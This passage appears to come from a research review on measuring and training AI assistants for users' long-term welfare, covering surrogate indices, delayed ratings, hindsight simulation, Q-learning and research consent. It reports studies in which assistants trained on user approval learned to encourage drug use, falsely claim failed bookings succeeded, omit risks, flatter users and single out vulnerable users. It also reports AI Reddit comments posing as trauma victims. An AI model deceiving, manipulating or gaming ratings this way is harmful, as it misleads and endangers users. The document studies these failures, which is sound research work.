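The index also requires comparability, meaning that people with the same S and X have the same average outcome in the experiment and in the older records. Neither comparability nor surrogacy can be tested with those two datasets alone, because neither records both the treatment and the late outcome for the same person. Athey and colleagues could test both assumptions because they had the hidden data. With six quarters of measurements, they found no sign that surrogacy failed for employment, while comparability failed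 by only about one percentage point. The estimate depends heavily on surrogacy, because without that assumption the same six quarters were consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

One proposal is to build a library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. For assistants, researchers would have to run several trials to the end before they could trust an index to shorten later ones.

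*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 A/B tests at Netflix, using 14 days of data on an outcome to predict the effect on the same outcome at day 63. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, calls an early reading of the same metric an "autosurrogate". The predicted and measured effects led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach if most changes have no detectable effect. Among the changes that showed a significant benefit at day 63, the index missed between 21% and 35%. Predicting a metric from its own earlier values is also easier than predicting life satisfaction from ratings of an assistant.

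### Treatments that continue

Unlike a job-training course, which ends, a new version of an assistant stays in use for months. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (Tran, Bibaut and Kallus, 2023) shows that the surrogate index then estimates what would happen if the treatment stopped when researchers took the early measurements, rather than what would happen if it continued.

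Suppose half of an assistant's users are stuck and half are progressing. Each week, 20% of stuck users start to progress with the old version, and 30% do with the new one. With either version, 10% of progressing users get stuck again each week. After one week, 60% of the new version's users are progressing, compared with 55% of the old version's. An index based on older records would predict later outcomes as if both groups then changed at the old version's rates, so the predicted gap would shrink to 0.1 percentage points by week 12. If people keep using the new version, the gap instead grows to 8.5 points by then.

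The method that Tran and colleagues developed at Netflix gets the larger figure by learning from the experiment itself how people's states change under each version, then projecting those changes forward. For a permanent treatment a, the value of being in state s is

q(s, a) = E[y | s, a] + γ · E[q(s′, a)]

where y is the outcome in the current period, s′ is the next state and γ sets how much later periods count. This is the same recursion as in Q-learning, except that the action never changes, so there is no maximum to take. The long-term effect is the average difference between q(s, new) and q(s, old) over people's starting states, multiplied by 1 − γ to express it per period. Their estimator also uses marginalized weights and is doubly robust.

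The method assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the future, and that the differences between the two groups keep developing as they did during the experiment. It also requires overlap in every state that people may reach later. It does not require surrogacy or older records with late outcomes.

Tran and colleagues tested the new method on simulated customers of a streaming service, with treatments that lasted from one period to forever. Its estimates matched the true effect each time. The surrogate index was right for the one-period treatment, but for longer treatments it was right only if the researchers kept measuring until the treatment ended. However, the new method's estimates were more variable, and the simulation followed the method's assumptions.

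People get used to assistants, which makes those assumptions doubtful for them. For example, a projection based on the first week of Kirk's trial could have missed how far the friendlier versions' early advantage would shrink. Researchers could add the number of earlier conversations to the state, but nobody in a one-week experiment has had twenty conversations with the new version, so overlap would fail. The method also needs an outcome that can be added up period by period, such as a weekly mood score. It could not use regret that appears only after three months.

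### Fast feedback and slow objectives

Early signals can also help a developer learn a policy. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) uses plentiful fast feedback to narrow the options and scarce slow feedback to choose among those that remain.

The developer first uses fast feedback to create a small family of policies. One way is to train with different weightings of several rewards, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Another is to adjust a finished policy, for instance by making its wording more varied. The developer then assigns these policies to users at random, waits for the slow outcome, and learns a rule π for choosing a policy for each type of user. The rule maximizes

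(1/n) Σ [π(a | x) / p] · r

where x describes the user, a is the policy that the user received, p is the probability of that assignment and r is the slow outcome. The ratio is an importance weight. Each user contributes only one slow choice, so the weights don't multiply over months of conversation.

Developers can need much less slow feedback if fast feedback determines most of a policy's parameters. In one numerical example, fast feedback determines 49 of 50 parameters, and the developer needs about 98% less slow feedback to determine the last one. Rastogi and colleagues presented the method at the NeurIPS 2025 conference and tested it in three main settings.

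| Setting | Fast feedback | Slow objective | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with a simulated child or expert | A language model's score for one reply | Another model's verdict on five turns | Better than giving every user the same policy |
| Suggestions of cuisines | Relevance of the reply | Simulated weekly return rate | Close to the best possible, with little loss of relevance |
| Video recommendations | Clicks | Simulated return rate | Higher than the alternatives, with some loss of clicks |

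The cuisine test also worked with a third, even slower objective. In the chat test, choosing the best reply one turn at a time could make the whole conversation worse, because replies that seemed acceptable individually did damage over five turns. The repeated reassurance in the romance example could do harm in the same way.

Every slow outcome in these tests was simulated, and five turns of chat is a much shorter span than three months of someone's life. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that few public datasets include real outcomes at several timescales. They also leave policies that respond to a changing state for future work, so the method does not yet replace Q-learning for a regime that adapts to the user's progress.

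The method also can't choose a policy that isn't in the family. If the developer trained every candidate on immediate approval, all of them might flatter users, and the slow feedback would only identify the least harmful one. A developer who cares about later welfare would need to include some candidates that users may not like at first, such as one that challenges them.

### Predicting an experiment before it runs

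Developers create more versions of an assistant than they can test on users. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026), a team at Meta tries to predict the result of an A/B test before any user sees the new version. Its framework has three layers:

- **Label and outcome.** A scoring model learns to predict some recorded behavior, and this behavior must represent the outcome that the A/B test measures.
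- **Score and behavior.** The score must respond to real differences between new assistants, including behavior that was rare in the training data.
- **Test cases and experiment.** The sample conversations, and the formula that turns scores into a predicted effect, must preserve the differences that appear among real users.

The order matters because a better formula at the end can't repair a label that measures the wrong thing.

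Meta's scoring model predicts whether a user will start a new session within six hours. Each candidate assistant answers 4,832 fixed test cases, and the model scores the replies. A formula then combines the average score with three other features to predict engagement over seven days. One of these features is whether the candidate is in a higher or lower capability tier than the current assistant.

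Li and colleagues compared predictions with results for 489 pairs of versions from 27 experiments. Their main test used 113 pairs from eight experiments that ran after they had finalized the formula. The formula predicted 75 significant effects, of which 58 were correct and none were in the wrong direction. The score alone predicted 72, of which 24 were correct and 31 were in the wrong direction. On the F1 measure, which combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of real effects found, the formula reached 81.1% and the score alone 34.3%.

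All 31 of those errors came from comparing models in different capability tiers, and an analysis of an earlier batch showed that the tier feature corrected them. For models in the same tier, the formula reached 66.7% and the score alone reached 63.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Li and colleagues use the predictions mainly to choose between training checkpoints and system prompts, which usually belong to the same tier, so the headline figure overstates the formula's advantage for that purpose.

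A developer could apply the same three checks to a model that predicts later welfare. Collecting enough experiments for the comparison would be difficult, since each would take months instead of a week to produce a result.

### Why return visits are a poor substitute for welfare

Much of this work treats engagement or retention (whether people keep using a product) as the long-term goal. Rastogi and colleagues use weekly returns and subscription renewals as their main example. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes reward models for the Chai chatbot platform that predict whether a conversation will continue, and evaluates them by thirty-day retention. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) justifies using people's "Love" reactions as a training reward partly because they correlate with long-term retention.

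Retention has some advantages over ratings. Providers can record it for every user without a survey, and people tend to abandon an assistant that is useless to them. But by this measure, the user who keeps returning for reassurance would still be a success, and a user who stops asking after a frank talk with the other person would be a failure.

Li and colleagues write that "engagement is not user welfare". Their six-hour label can't distinguish people who return because the assistant helped from people who return because it didn't, and they warn that a system tuned to it could prolong conversations unnecessarily. So they recommend using the predictions only to decide what to test, and leaving launch decisions to experiments and human review. But those experiments also measure engagement, so they can't show whether a version that brings people back also makes them lonelier.

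An early signal that predicts retention may not predict welfare, even if retention is correlated with welfare. If reactions correlate at 0.6 with retention, and retention correlates at 0.6 with welfare, the correlation between reactions and welfare can be anywhere from −0.28 to 1, so researchers have to measure it directly.

### Asking users to rate an answer again

Another early signal is how people rate an answer after they have had a chance to use it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE to collect such ratings. When someone discusses one of nine topics with an assistant, such as travel, shopping or relationships, BITE prompts them to rate the conversation. It then monitors their Gmail for a message on the same topic with similar wording, such as a hotel booking after a conversation about a trip. When one arrives,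 BITE shows them the old conversation and asks whether they would now rate it differently.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, 71 of which received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first.

| Quality rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | Above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | Above 0.1 |
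| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

People mostly lowered their trust. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy was no longer in force. Others changed their minds after trying an idea or checking another source.

The evidence is thin, because only one of the five qualities, trust, changed significantly, and that change would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests. If the first ratings were already near the top of the five-point scale, they also had more room to fall than to rise. Homework was the subject of 69% of the conversations. Advice about a relationship may never lead to an email, so BITE would often miss the cases where a delayed rating matters most.

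BITE's consent design is more developed. Participants agree to take part at the start, but this does not include sharing their browsing history. BITE records the sites they visit, the page titles and the times on their own computer. When a second rating is due, it shows the user the period between the conversation and the email and requests the relevant browsing from that period only, which the user can refuse each time. Most participants were comfortable with this, although three wanted finer control, such as approving individual pages. The staged consent covers only browsing history, since BITE must already read conversations and open emails to time its requests.

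A second rating is closer to an outcome than the first because the user may have acted on the advice or discovered that it was wrong. But it still measures the user's opinion of the answer rather than how the user's life is going. Someone who followed good advice and had bad luck may rate it lower, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues could not rule out hindsight bias. The user also can't know what would have happened after a different answer. A second rating also wouldn't reveal flattery whose appeal lasts, as it did in Ibrahim's trial. It could still be useful in a surrogate index if researchers showed that it predicts a three-month outcome better than the first rating does.

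### When training targets the surrogate

A surrogate that predicts a late outcome well can stop predicting it once a developer trains an assistant to maximize the surrogate. Training changes how the assistant gets high scores, and the old relationship between score and outcome may not hold for the new behavior.

Suppose an answer can earn a higher rating by being more helpful or more flattering. A rating point earned through help adds 5 points to later life satisfaction, and a point earned through flattery takes away 5. In the provider's old conversations, 80% of the variation in ratings comes from help, so each extra rating point predicts a gain of

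0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 points

The provider then trains a model to earn higher ratings. Flattery turns out to be easier to learn, and it supplies 80% of the improvement. Each extra rating point now changes life satisfaction by

0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 5 = −3 points

If training raises ratings by 2 points, the surrogate predicts a gain of 6 points, but users actually lose 6. The prediction was accurate for the old conversations, and more of them would not have revealed the problem. As in the clickbait problem, the short-term signal improves while users end up worse off, but here training itself finds the responses that cause this.

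A model can predict a user's reaction almost perfectly even if that reaction is not a good thing to maximize. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that, across ten past updates to an assistant, the reward model's predicted rate of "Love" reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with the real rate. The paper still advises combining the reward model with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because on its own it would give too much weight to a positive tone.

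It is safer to use a surrogate to compare a few versions that developers built for other reasons than to train on it, because training is more likely to exploit the surrogate's errors. Comparison becomes riskier as developers choose the highest scorer from more candidates. In preference-based training, the penalty for moving away from the starting model limits the damage, but it also limits the possible improvement.

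The most direct safeguard is to keep measuring the late outcome in a random sample of users and never train on that sample. In the example, a follow-up in week 12 would show a loss of 6 points where the surrogate had predicted a gain. The provider could then refit the surrogate on the new conversations, but this would work only if the records distinguished help from flattery. If they contained only the overall rating, the new regression would link higher ratings to lower welfare, and a model trained on it would learn to avoid both help and flattery.

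## Attempts to train assistants on later outcomes

To train an assistant on later outcomes, a developer needs an outcome for every course of conversation in the training data. Researchers measure real outcomes in people. A simulated outcome comes from a language model that plays the user or predicts what would happen to them. A constructed outcome comes from a rule or grade researchers chose, such as the number of texts in a sequence that are labeled "good". Researchers who train language models have mostly used simulated or constructed outcomes, which they can produce quickly and in large numbers.

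### When users' approval is the target

Providers can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks for free, which makes them a tempting training signal. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model would learn from such feedback. A language model simulated the users and rated the assistant, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Training made highly rated behavior more likely and poorly rated behavior less likely, and the updated assistant then talked to more simulated users.

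| What the user wanted | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|
| Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage it |
| A booking that failed because of an error the user couldn't see | Claim that it had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| An answer to a political question | Agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme |

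The original model almost always behaved safely, but the harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

In the drug-use setting, the researchers also tried a more realistic mix of users, in which only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognize these users from background information and gave harmful encouragement only to them. It scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Average later welfare could also miss this kind of harm. If a new model raised later satisfaction by 1 point for 98% of users and lowered it by 30 points for the other 2%, the average would still rise by 0.38 points.

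Adding safety examples to the training data did little to prevent the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, and it stopped the assistant from lying about bookings. But the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. A model's stated concern for users is therefore poor evidence that it serves their welfare.

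The setting about risky advice included a short delay in which simulated users acted on the advice. Those who tried the harmful activity enjoyed it and tended to rate the assistant higher in the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, but it illustrates a real problem with later ratings. They help only if they come after the harm has appeared, and someone who enjoys a first cigarette may not regret it for years.

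Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps. Training became unstable, and the resulting models were not noticeably more harmful than those trained over one or two steps. They attribute these results to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve. Training for later welfare would need the same methods, so a flawed welfare measure could do more damage than a flawed immediate rating.

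OpenAI's flattering GPT‑4o update could not isolate the effect of training on users' clicks, but an experiment with real people tested how training on immediate approval affects advice.

### Letting the rater see the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, start from the fact that anyone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out. The assistant can influence that guess. If it falsely tells a shopper that a television has the 8K resolution they need, the shopper expects to be happy with it and gives a high rating. The researchers distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation:

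Foresight value = E[U(s)], with s drawn from the user's beliefs after the conversation

Hindsight value = E[U(s)], with s drawn from a world model

Here, s is the true situation, such as what the television can do, and U is how well things turn out for the user. A world model is a program that predicts consequences. The assistant can raise the foresight value by giving the user false beliefs. If the world model's input excludes the conversation, the assistant can raise the hindsight value only by leading the user to a better decision.

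In hindsight simulation, the rater sees a simulated consequence before giving a rating. A language model plays a shopper, talks to the assistant and decides whether to buy. The shopper then learns whether the product meets its requirement before rating the service. The rest of the training works like ordinary preference-based training. Llama-3.1-70B played the shopper and, as the world model, simulated the outcomes used in training.

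To check the results, the researchers calculated a utility for each decision. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when an $800 model would have been suitable scored 0.8. Simulated satisfaction rose during training on immediate ratings while utility fell below zero, but both rose during training with hindsight.

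The researchers then tested the finished models on 200 people. Each person received a shopping requirement, asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers could return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
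|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings did not differ meaningfully between the models. The gap appeared when people learned what they had bought. The model trained with hindsight also did better outside shopping, scoring 0.50 on a set of tests for invented facts, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the model trained on immediate ratings.

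However, the purchases were imaginary, and the second rating came in the same session as the first. The researchers could also look up the right answer in a table of product features, but no such table exists for advice about romantic relationships. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that problems with many stages will need more adaptive simulations.

They also argue that errors in the world model give the assistant no incentive to mislead people, because the errors don't depend on what the assistant says. But if the simulation were too optimistic about frank talks, training would still favor an assistant that recommends them to people for whom they would go badly.

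Training with simulated users can also produce behavior that doesn't suit real users. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model trained on tasks in which it sometimes had to ask a simulated user for missing information. The model then asked unnecessary questions in other conversations. Its developers reduced the problem by penalizing replies that added needless questions or asked for clarification instead of answering.

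### From a final score to individual replies

Whatever the source of the outcome, training has to turn one score for a long conversation into changes in individual replies. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, do this by training a model to imitate old conversations while giving more weight to those that ended well. The model maximizes the average, over old conversations, of

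r · Σ log π(aₜ | Hₜ)

where r is the score for the whole conversation, aₜ is the assistant's reply at step t and Hₜ is the history up to then. Ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations is the special case in which every r is 1.

This objective avoids importance weights, which soon become unusable for long texts. The value of a new model is the average of W · r, where W is the importance weight of an old conversation and r is its score. W is never smaller than 1 + log W, so replacing W with 1 + log W gives a lower bound on that value, provided that no score is negative. The logarithm turns a product over all the replies into a sum, and dropping the parts that don't depend on the new model leaves the objective above. The bound is close when the new model resembles the old one, but loose otherwise. For example, 1 + log W is 1.18 when W is 1.2, but only 5.6 when W is 100.

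The method also evaluates each reply using outcomes that depend on the old policy's later replies. In the romance study, this would make the worse first reply, reassurance, more likely. If the model is flexible enough, one round of training makes each reply's new probability proportional to its old probability times the average score that followed it. The average score was 53.4 after reassurance in week 0 and 51.5 after a challenge, so the probability of reassurance would rise from 50% to 50.9%. Those averages include the effects of second replies chosen by coin toss, which also made the one-stage comparison misleading.

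The same round of training would improve the second reply. For example, users stuck after a challenge would receive another challenge 65% of the time instead of 50%. New data collected with the improved model would then favor a challenge in week 0, by 54.3 to 53.4, but collecting it would take another three months. Q-learning finds the better first reply in the original data.

Mukherjee and colleagues also developed a version that standardizes the scores. They run the model several times on the same task, subtract the average score from each score and divide by the standard deviation. Without this step, if every score lay between 9 and 10, the model would learn to imitate poor conversations almost as strongly as good ones. A real user can't repeat the same three months, so a developer would have to subtract a predicted score for similar users instead.

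The experiments used a constructed outcome, GPT-4o's grade for a whole conversation. In each conversation, a scripted user asked an exam, database or mathematics question, encouraged the model to think harder, and then requested a final answer. Across six benchmarks, each tested with and without written reasoning, the standardized version had the highest accuracy in 7 of 12 experiments.

The grades did not always match accuracy. On the database questions with written reasoning, the trained model was right 65% of the time and the original model 20%, but GPT-4o gave the trained model a lower overall grade, 4.9 against 5.7. Training was meant to raise that grade, so it is unclear why accuracy rose. The model may partly have learned to give its answer in the expected form. The scripted user followed the same three steps whatever the assistant wrote, so the experiments did not test whether the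 method can handle replies that change what a person does next.

### Q-learning when the action is text

Zhang, Wang and Dhillon (2025), in *Policy Learning with a Natural Language Action Space*, apply the backward recursion of treatment-regime Q-learning directly to text. They imagine a psychiatrist who drafts advice for a patient and a language model that edits it. The psychiatrist builds on the edited version, the model edits again, and the effect on the patient becomes known only at the end. Q-learning normally compares the scores of all the available actions, but there are far too many possible edits for that. Zhang and colleagues search for a good one instead, starting with the last stage:

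1. They train a text classifier to predict the final outcome from the history and the current text. This classifier is the Q-function.
2. They turn the current text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and change those numbers in small steps to raise the classifier's predicted probability of a good outcome.
3. They convert the changed embedding back into words.
4. They use the classifier's score for the improved version as the pseudo-outcome for the stage before, and repeat the procedure there.

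The search in step 2 is called gradient ascent. If e is the embedding and h the history, each step is

e ← e + η · ∇ log P(good outcome | h, e)

where the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which the predicted probability rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. This is possible because the numbers in an embedding can change gradually, whereas words can't.

Turning an altered embedding into readable text is the difficult part. The researchers trained T5, an older language model, on 10,000 news summaries to reproduce its input text. One half of T5 turns text into an embedding, and the other half turns the embedding back into text. The researchers altered the embedding between these two stages. Among the steps that improved the predicted outcome, they kept the one whose text another model, GPT-2-Large, scored as most natural. In one case, the method changed "Avoid reaching out for social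 support" to "Consider reaching out for social support".

That sentence comes from the paper's mental-health test, which combined real questionnaire answers with generated messages. The answers came from a year-long study in which medical interns filled out a depression questionnaire. The messages the interns received were not public, so the researchers had GPT-4o write replacements. Every three months, they identified the symptom that had worsened most for each intern and attached a suggestion about it. They deliberately made half of the suggestions bad, such as more screen time before bed.

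The outcome was also constructed, by counting the good suggestions in a sequence of two. It did not include a later depression score or any other measure of the interns' health. No intern received the edited suggestions. The other two tests used hate speech and Yelp reviews, and the goal was to make the texts less toxic or more positive.

The table shows the percentage of edited texts that a separately trained classifier labeled good. It compares the best two-stage version with a version that put all the bad texts in one stage, and with two existing methods for changing a text's style.

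| Task | Two-stage | One-stage | Prompt-based editing | Delete and retrieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-health suggestions | 57.3 | 23.7 | 23.1 | 23.3 |
| Hate speech | 63.5 | 67.3 | 55.9 | 43.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5 | 72.9 | 74.8 | 88.0 |

People rated only the Yelp results. Three graduate students judged edits of 50 reviews for fluency, faithfulness to the original and positive tone. They counted 45.3% of the method's edits as successful, compared with 41.0% for prompt-based editing, 26% for delete and retrieve, and 78% for edits written by people. Zhang and colleagues also tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on a small GPT-2 model. It failed to learn from their limited data, but this is little evidence of how PPO would perform with a modern model.

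These tests do not show whether the method can find delayed effects. The final score was a count of good texts, so improving each text separately would have given the highest total. In the romance example, by contrast, a challenge is the better first reply only because of what the assistant can do afterwards. The researchers also paired good and bad texts at random for training, so there was no confounding for the method to correct.

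Gradient ascent would also make the surrogate problem worse with real outcomes, because it favors any text the classifier scores highly, including text scored highly by mistake. It turned one reviewer's complaint about not eating the food into garbled praise for the taste. Choosing the most natural wording keeps the text readable, but it isn't evidence that similar advice appeared in the data or helped anyone.

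### Learning when to give advice

Training on real outcomes is easier when they arrive within minutes. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) used Q-learning to choose how an AI should help someone with a series of decisions. Murphy, a pioneer of treatment regimes, was a coauthor.

Participants read about a fictional person and chose which of two sets of exercises suited that person better. For each question, the system could give no help, state a relevant fact, make a recommendation and explain it, or let the participant click to see the recommendation. The researchers deliberately made about a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

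They first collected data from 142 people, who received the four kinds of help largely at random and took short tests without help. The reward for each decision was

r = (1 − λ) · p + λ · d

where p is 1 if the person answered the current question correctly and d is 1 if they later answered a test question on the same concept correctly. Setting λ to 0 trains the system for immediate accuracy, and setting it to 1 trains it for learning. Within each block of questions, the researchers used only one kind of help per concept, which made it easier to link the later test answer to that help.

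The team used the incremental form of Q-learning, with 64 possible states. Each state recorded the concept, what the person knew, whether the AI's recommendation was right, and whether the person scored high or low on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard. The team then tested the learned policies on new people.

| Comparison | First experiment (316 people) | Second experiment (964 people) |
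|---|---|---|
| Immediate accuracy: accuracy policy against fixed or random help | Better than always recommending and explaining | Better than all three alternatives |
| Later test: learning policy against accuracy policy | Better only for people low in need for cognition | No detectable difference |
| Later test: learning policy against fixed or random help | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

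Accuracy improved consistently, but partly because the policy had access to whether each recommendation was right. It often gave no help when the recommendation was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that having this information is unrealistic. A real assistant would have to estimate its own chance of error.

Learning was harder to improve than accuracy. Every practice question gave information about accuracy, while only a few test questions gave information about learning. The researchers also suspect they weakened the effect in the second experiment by cutting the practice questions from 21 to 15 to make room for a longer test. Among people low in need for cognition, the simple rule of always giving an explanation without a recommendation led to more learning than always giving both, and no learned policy was detectably better than this rule.

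Participants' impressions were a poor guide to how much they had learned. In the second experiment, those high in need for cognition felt they had learned more with the accuracy policy than with the learning policy, but their test scores did not differ detectably. A developer who relied on those impressions to train an assistant to help people learn would have chosen the accuracy policy.

The experiments trained for accuracy and learning, and neither showed a significant effect on how much people enjoyed the task, although an announcement by Harvard's engineering school quotes Krzysztof Gajos, one of the researchers, as saying that "we can optimize for human happiness". Each session in the second experiment took about 14 minutes, so even the later test came soon after the help. Still, the researchers learned policies from real people's later performance and tested those policies on new people,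 which the experiments with language models did not do.

### Real users and later welfare

| Experiment | What training changed | Outcome used in training | When the outcome arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | A language model's replies | Simulated: ratings by a model | During the conversation |
| Liang and colleagues | A language model's replies | Simulated: ratings after an imaginary purchase | After the purchase |
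| Mukherjee and colleagues | A language model's replies | Constructed: a grade from GPT-4o | At the end of three steps |
| Zhang and colleagues | Edits to short texts | Constructed: a count of good texts | At the end of two stages |
| Buçinca and colleagues | The choice among four kinds of help | Real: correct answers | Immediately or within minutes |

None of these experiments trained a language model on how real users were doing weeks after its replies. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains models on real conversations, using what users write in response to the assistant and their longer conversation history. A user's later report that a suggestion didn't work provides more information than an immediate click. But this feedback includes only what users choose to tell the assistant, so it misses those who give up without saying so.

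That paper's experiments used a fixed set of conversations, but it proposes that deployed models learn continuously from new ones. This would resemble the training loop that Williams and colleagues simulated, except that any vulnerable users would be real. A developer who tried it would need to check for harm among small groups of users as well as on average.

In August 2026, Anderson et al. and Mitchell et al. were still arguing that training should include long-term outcomes. Mitchell et al. added that a model of how using an assistant changes people could help detect problems as they develop.

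The work on exercise advice could be adapted into a modest first experiment. A developer could replace the four kinds of help with four instructions to an existing assistant, and the later test question with a questionnaire several weeks after the conversations. Q-learning would then be used only to learn which instruction to choose, so the developer would not need to search through possible texts or simulate anyone's life. The main difficulty would be collecting enough data, because each participant would provide one outcome after several weeks instead of dozens of answers in fifteen minutes.

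## Consent, privacy and the power to change what users want

A developer who wanted to run the romance study would need users to agree to have their advice chosen twice by coin toss, to answer questions about their lives for three months, and to let the developer use their answers to train an assistant for other people.

A user might accept some of this and refuse the rest, for instance by answering the questionnaire but keeping their conversations out of training. Training is the hardest part to reverse, because deleting a user's records afterward doesn't remove what the model learned from them. Someone who leaves in week 6, by contrast, can stop receiving randomized replies at once. The developer could delay training until the last follow-up and give people a final chance to withdraw their data before it starts.

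The other person in the romance does not give consent, even though the conversations describe them and the advice may affect how the user treats them. Anderson and colleagues want a well-being mode to include constraints against harming other people. Researchers would be unable to detect such harm from a questionnaire that only the user fills in.

### Consent once or at each stage

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) asked for consent once, at enrollment. They invited 4.97 million registered US voters to use a custom-built assistant, and 4,423 enrolled. The consent form gave the study's length and payments, and warned that people might encounter persuasive information. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomized 3,160 participants. For the next eight weeks, the assistant argued against the views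 of 1,422 of them on universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally, and it did not reveal its instructions.

People can therefore agree to a range of treatments without knowing which one they will get. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes experiments in which people consented but did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the researchers told participants at the end which it had been. But a general warning doesn't remove all resentment. The people Velez's assistant tried to persuade were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Fewer than one in a thousand of the people invited enrolled, so volunteer bias is also a concern.

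The alternative is to ask for consent again at each stage, as BITE does before it collects browsing history. This lets people decide with some experience of the treatment, but asking after they have been assigned the next reply can bias the comparison. Suppose 100 users are stuck after a first challenge. If researchers ask before the second coin toss and 30 refuse, the toss splits the other 70 at random between another challenge and reassurance, and the comparison is sound for people willing to continue. If researchers ask after the toss, 20 of the 50 users assigned another challenge might leave while everyone assigned reassurance stays. The 30 who remain are probably those who respond best to challenges, so the challenge will look better than it is. A reasonable compromise is to explain the whole schedule at enrollment and remind people before each toss that they can stop.

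### Clinical trials and product tests

US rules require informed consent and ethics review for trials of drugs and medical devices, even when a company pays for and runs them, but no such general requirement covers ordinary product tests. Under the Common Rule, the US policy for protecting people in research, informed consent and a chance to opt out are best practice in most cases, but the policy generally doesn't bind a private company that experiments on its own users. A university researcher might therefore need an ethics board's approval to randomly assign users one of two replies, while a technology company might need only a manager's. University review can also be light, and boards at Yale and Columbia judged the study by Velez and colleagues exempt.

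Facebook's emotional contagion study fell into this gap. For one week in January 2012, the company altered the News Feed, the stream of friends' posts, for 689,003 users. For some users, it left out each post containing positive words with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user. For others, it did the same with negative words. Comparison groups lost a similar share of posts at random. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words themselves, but the drop was only 0.1 percentage points.

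Kramer, Guillory and Hancock wrote in their 2014 paper that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they signed up. Two of the three were at Cornell University, whose review board decided that the work fell outside its program because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The effects were tiny, but their size doesn't answer the two main objections identified in *Emotional Contagion*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*: users had consented to nothing beyond the standard terms, and no outside party had meaningfully reviewed the study.

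In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014), the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. The journal did not withdraw the paper. Facebook and the lead researcher apologized. *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) notes that the backlash surprised the researchers, the journal and the company.

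In the second case, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own opinions, without any consent from its users. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some of the accounts, which posted between November 2024 and March 2025, posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analyzed 1,532 of the comments in *How Far Did They Go?* and found that the AI claimed an identity or personal experience of its own in 43% of them. The researchers had also used AI to infer users' gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting histories. According to The Decoder, the instructions to the model falsely stated that users had given informed consent.

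404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had given the researchers non-binding advice to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The researchers told the forum's moderators only after the experiment had ended. The university formally warned the lead researcher, although it considered the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish. The committee promised stricter reviews and consultation with online communities. Zurich's data protection commissioner told SWI swissinfo.ch that the apparent profiling of users raised concerns about possible legal violations.

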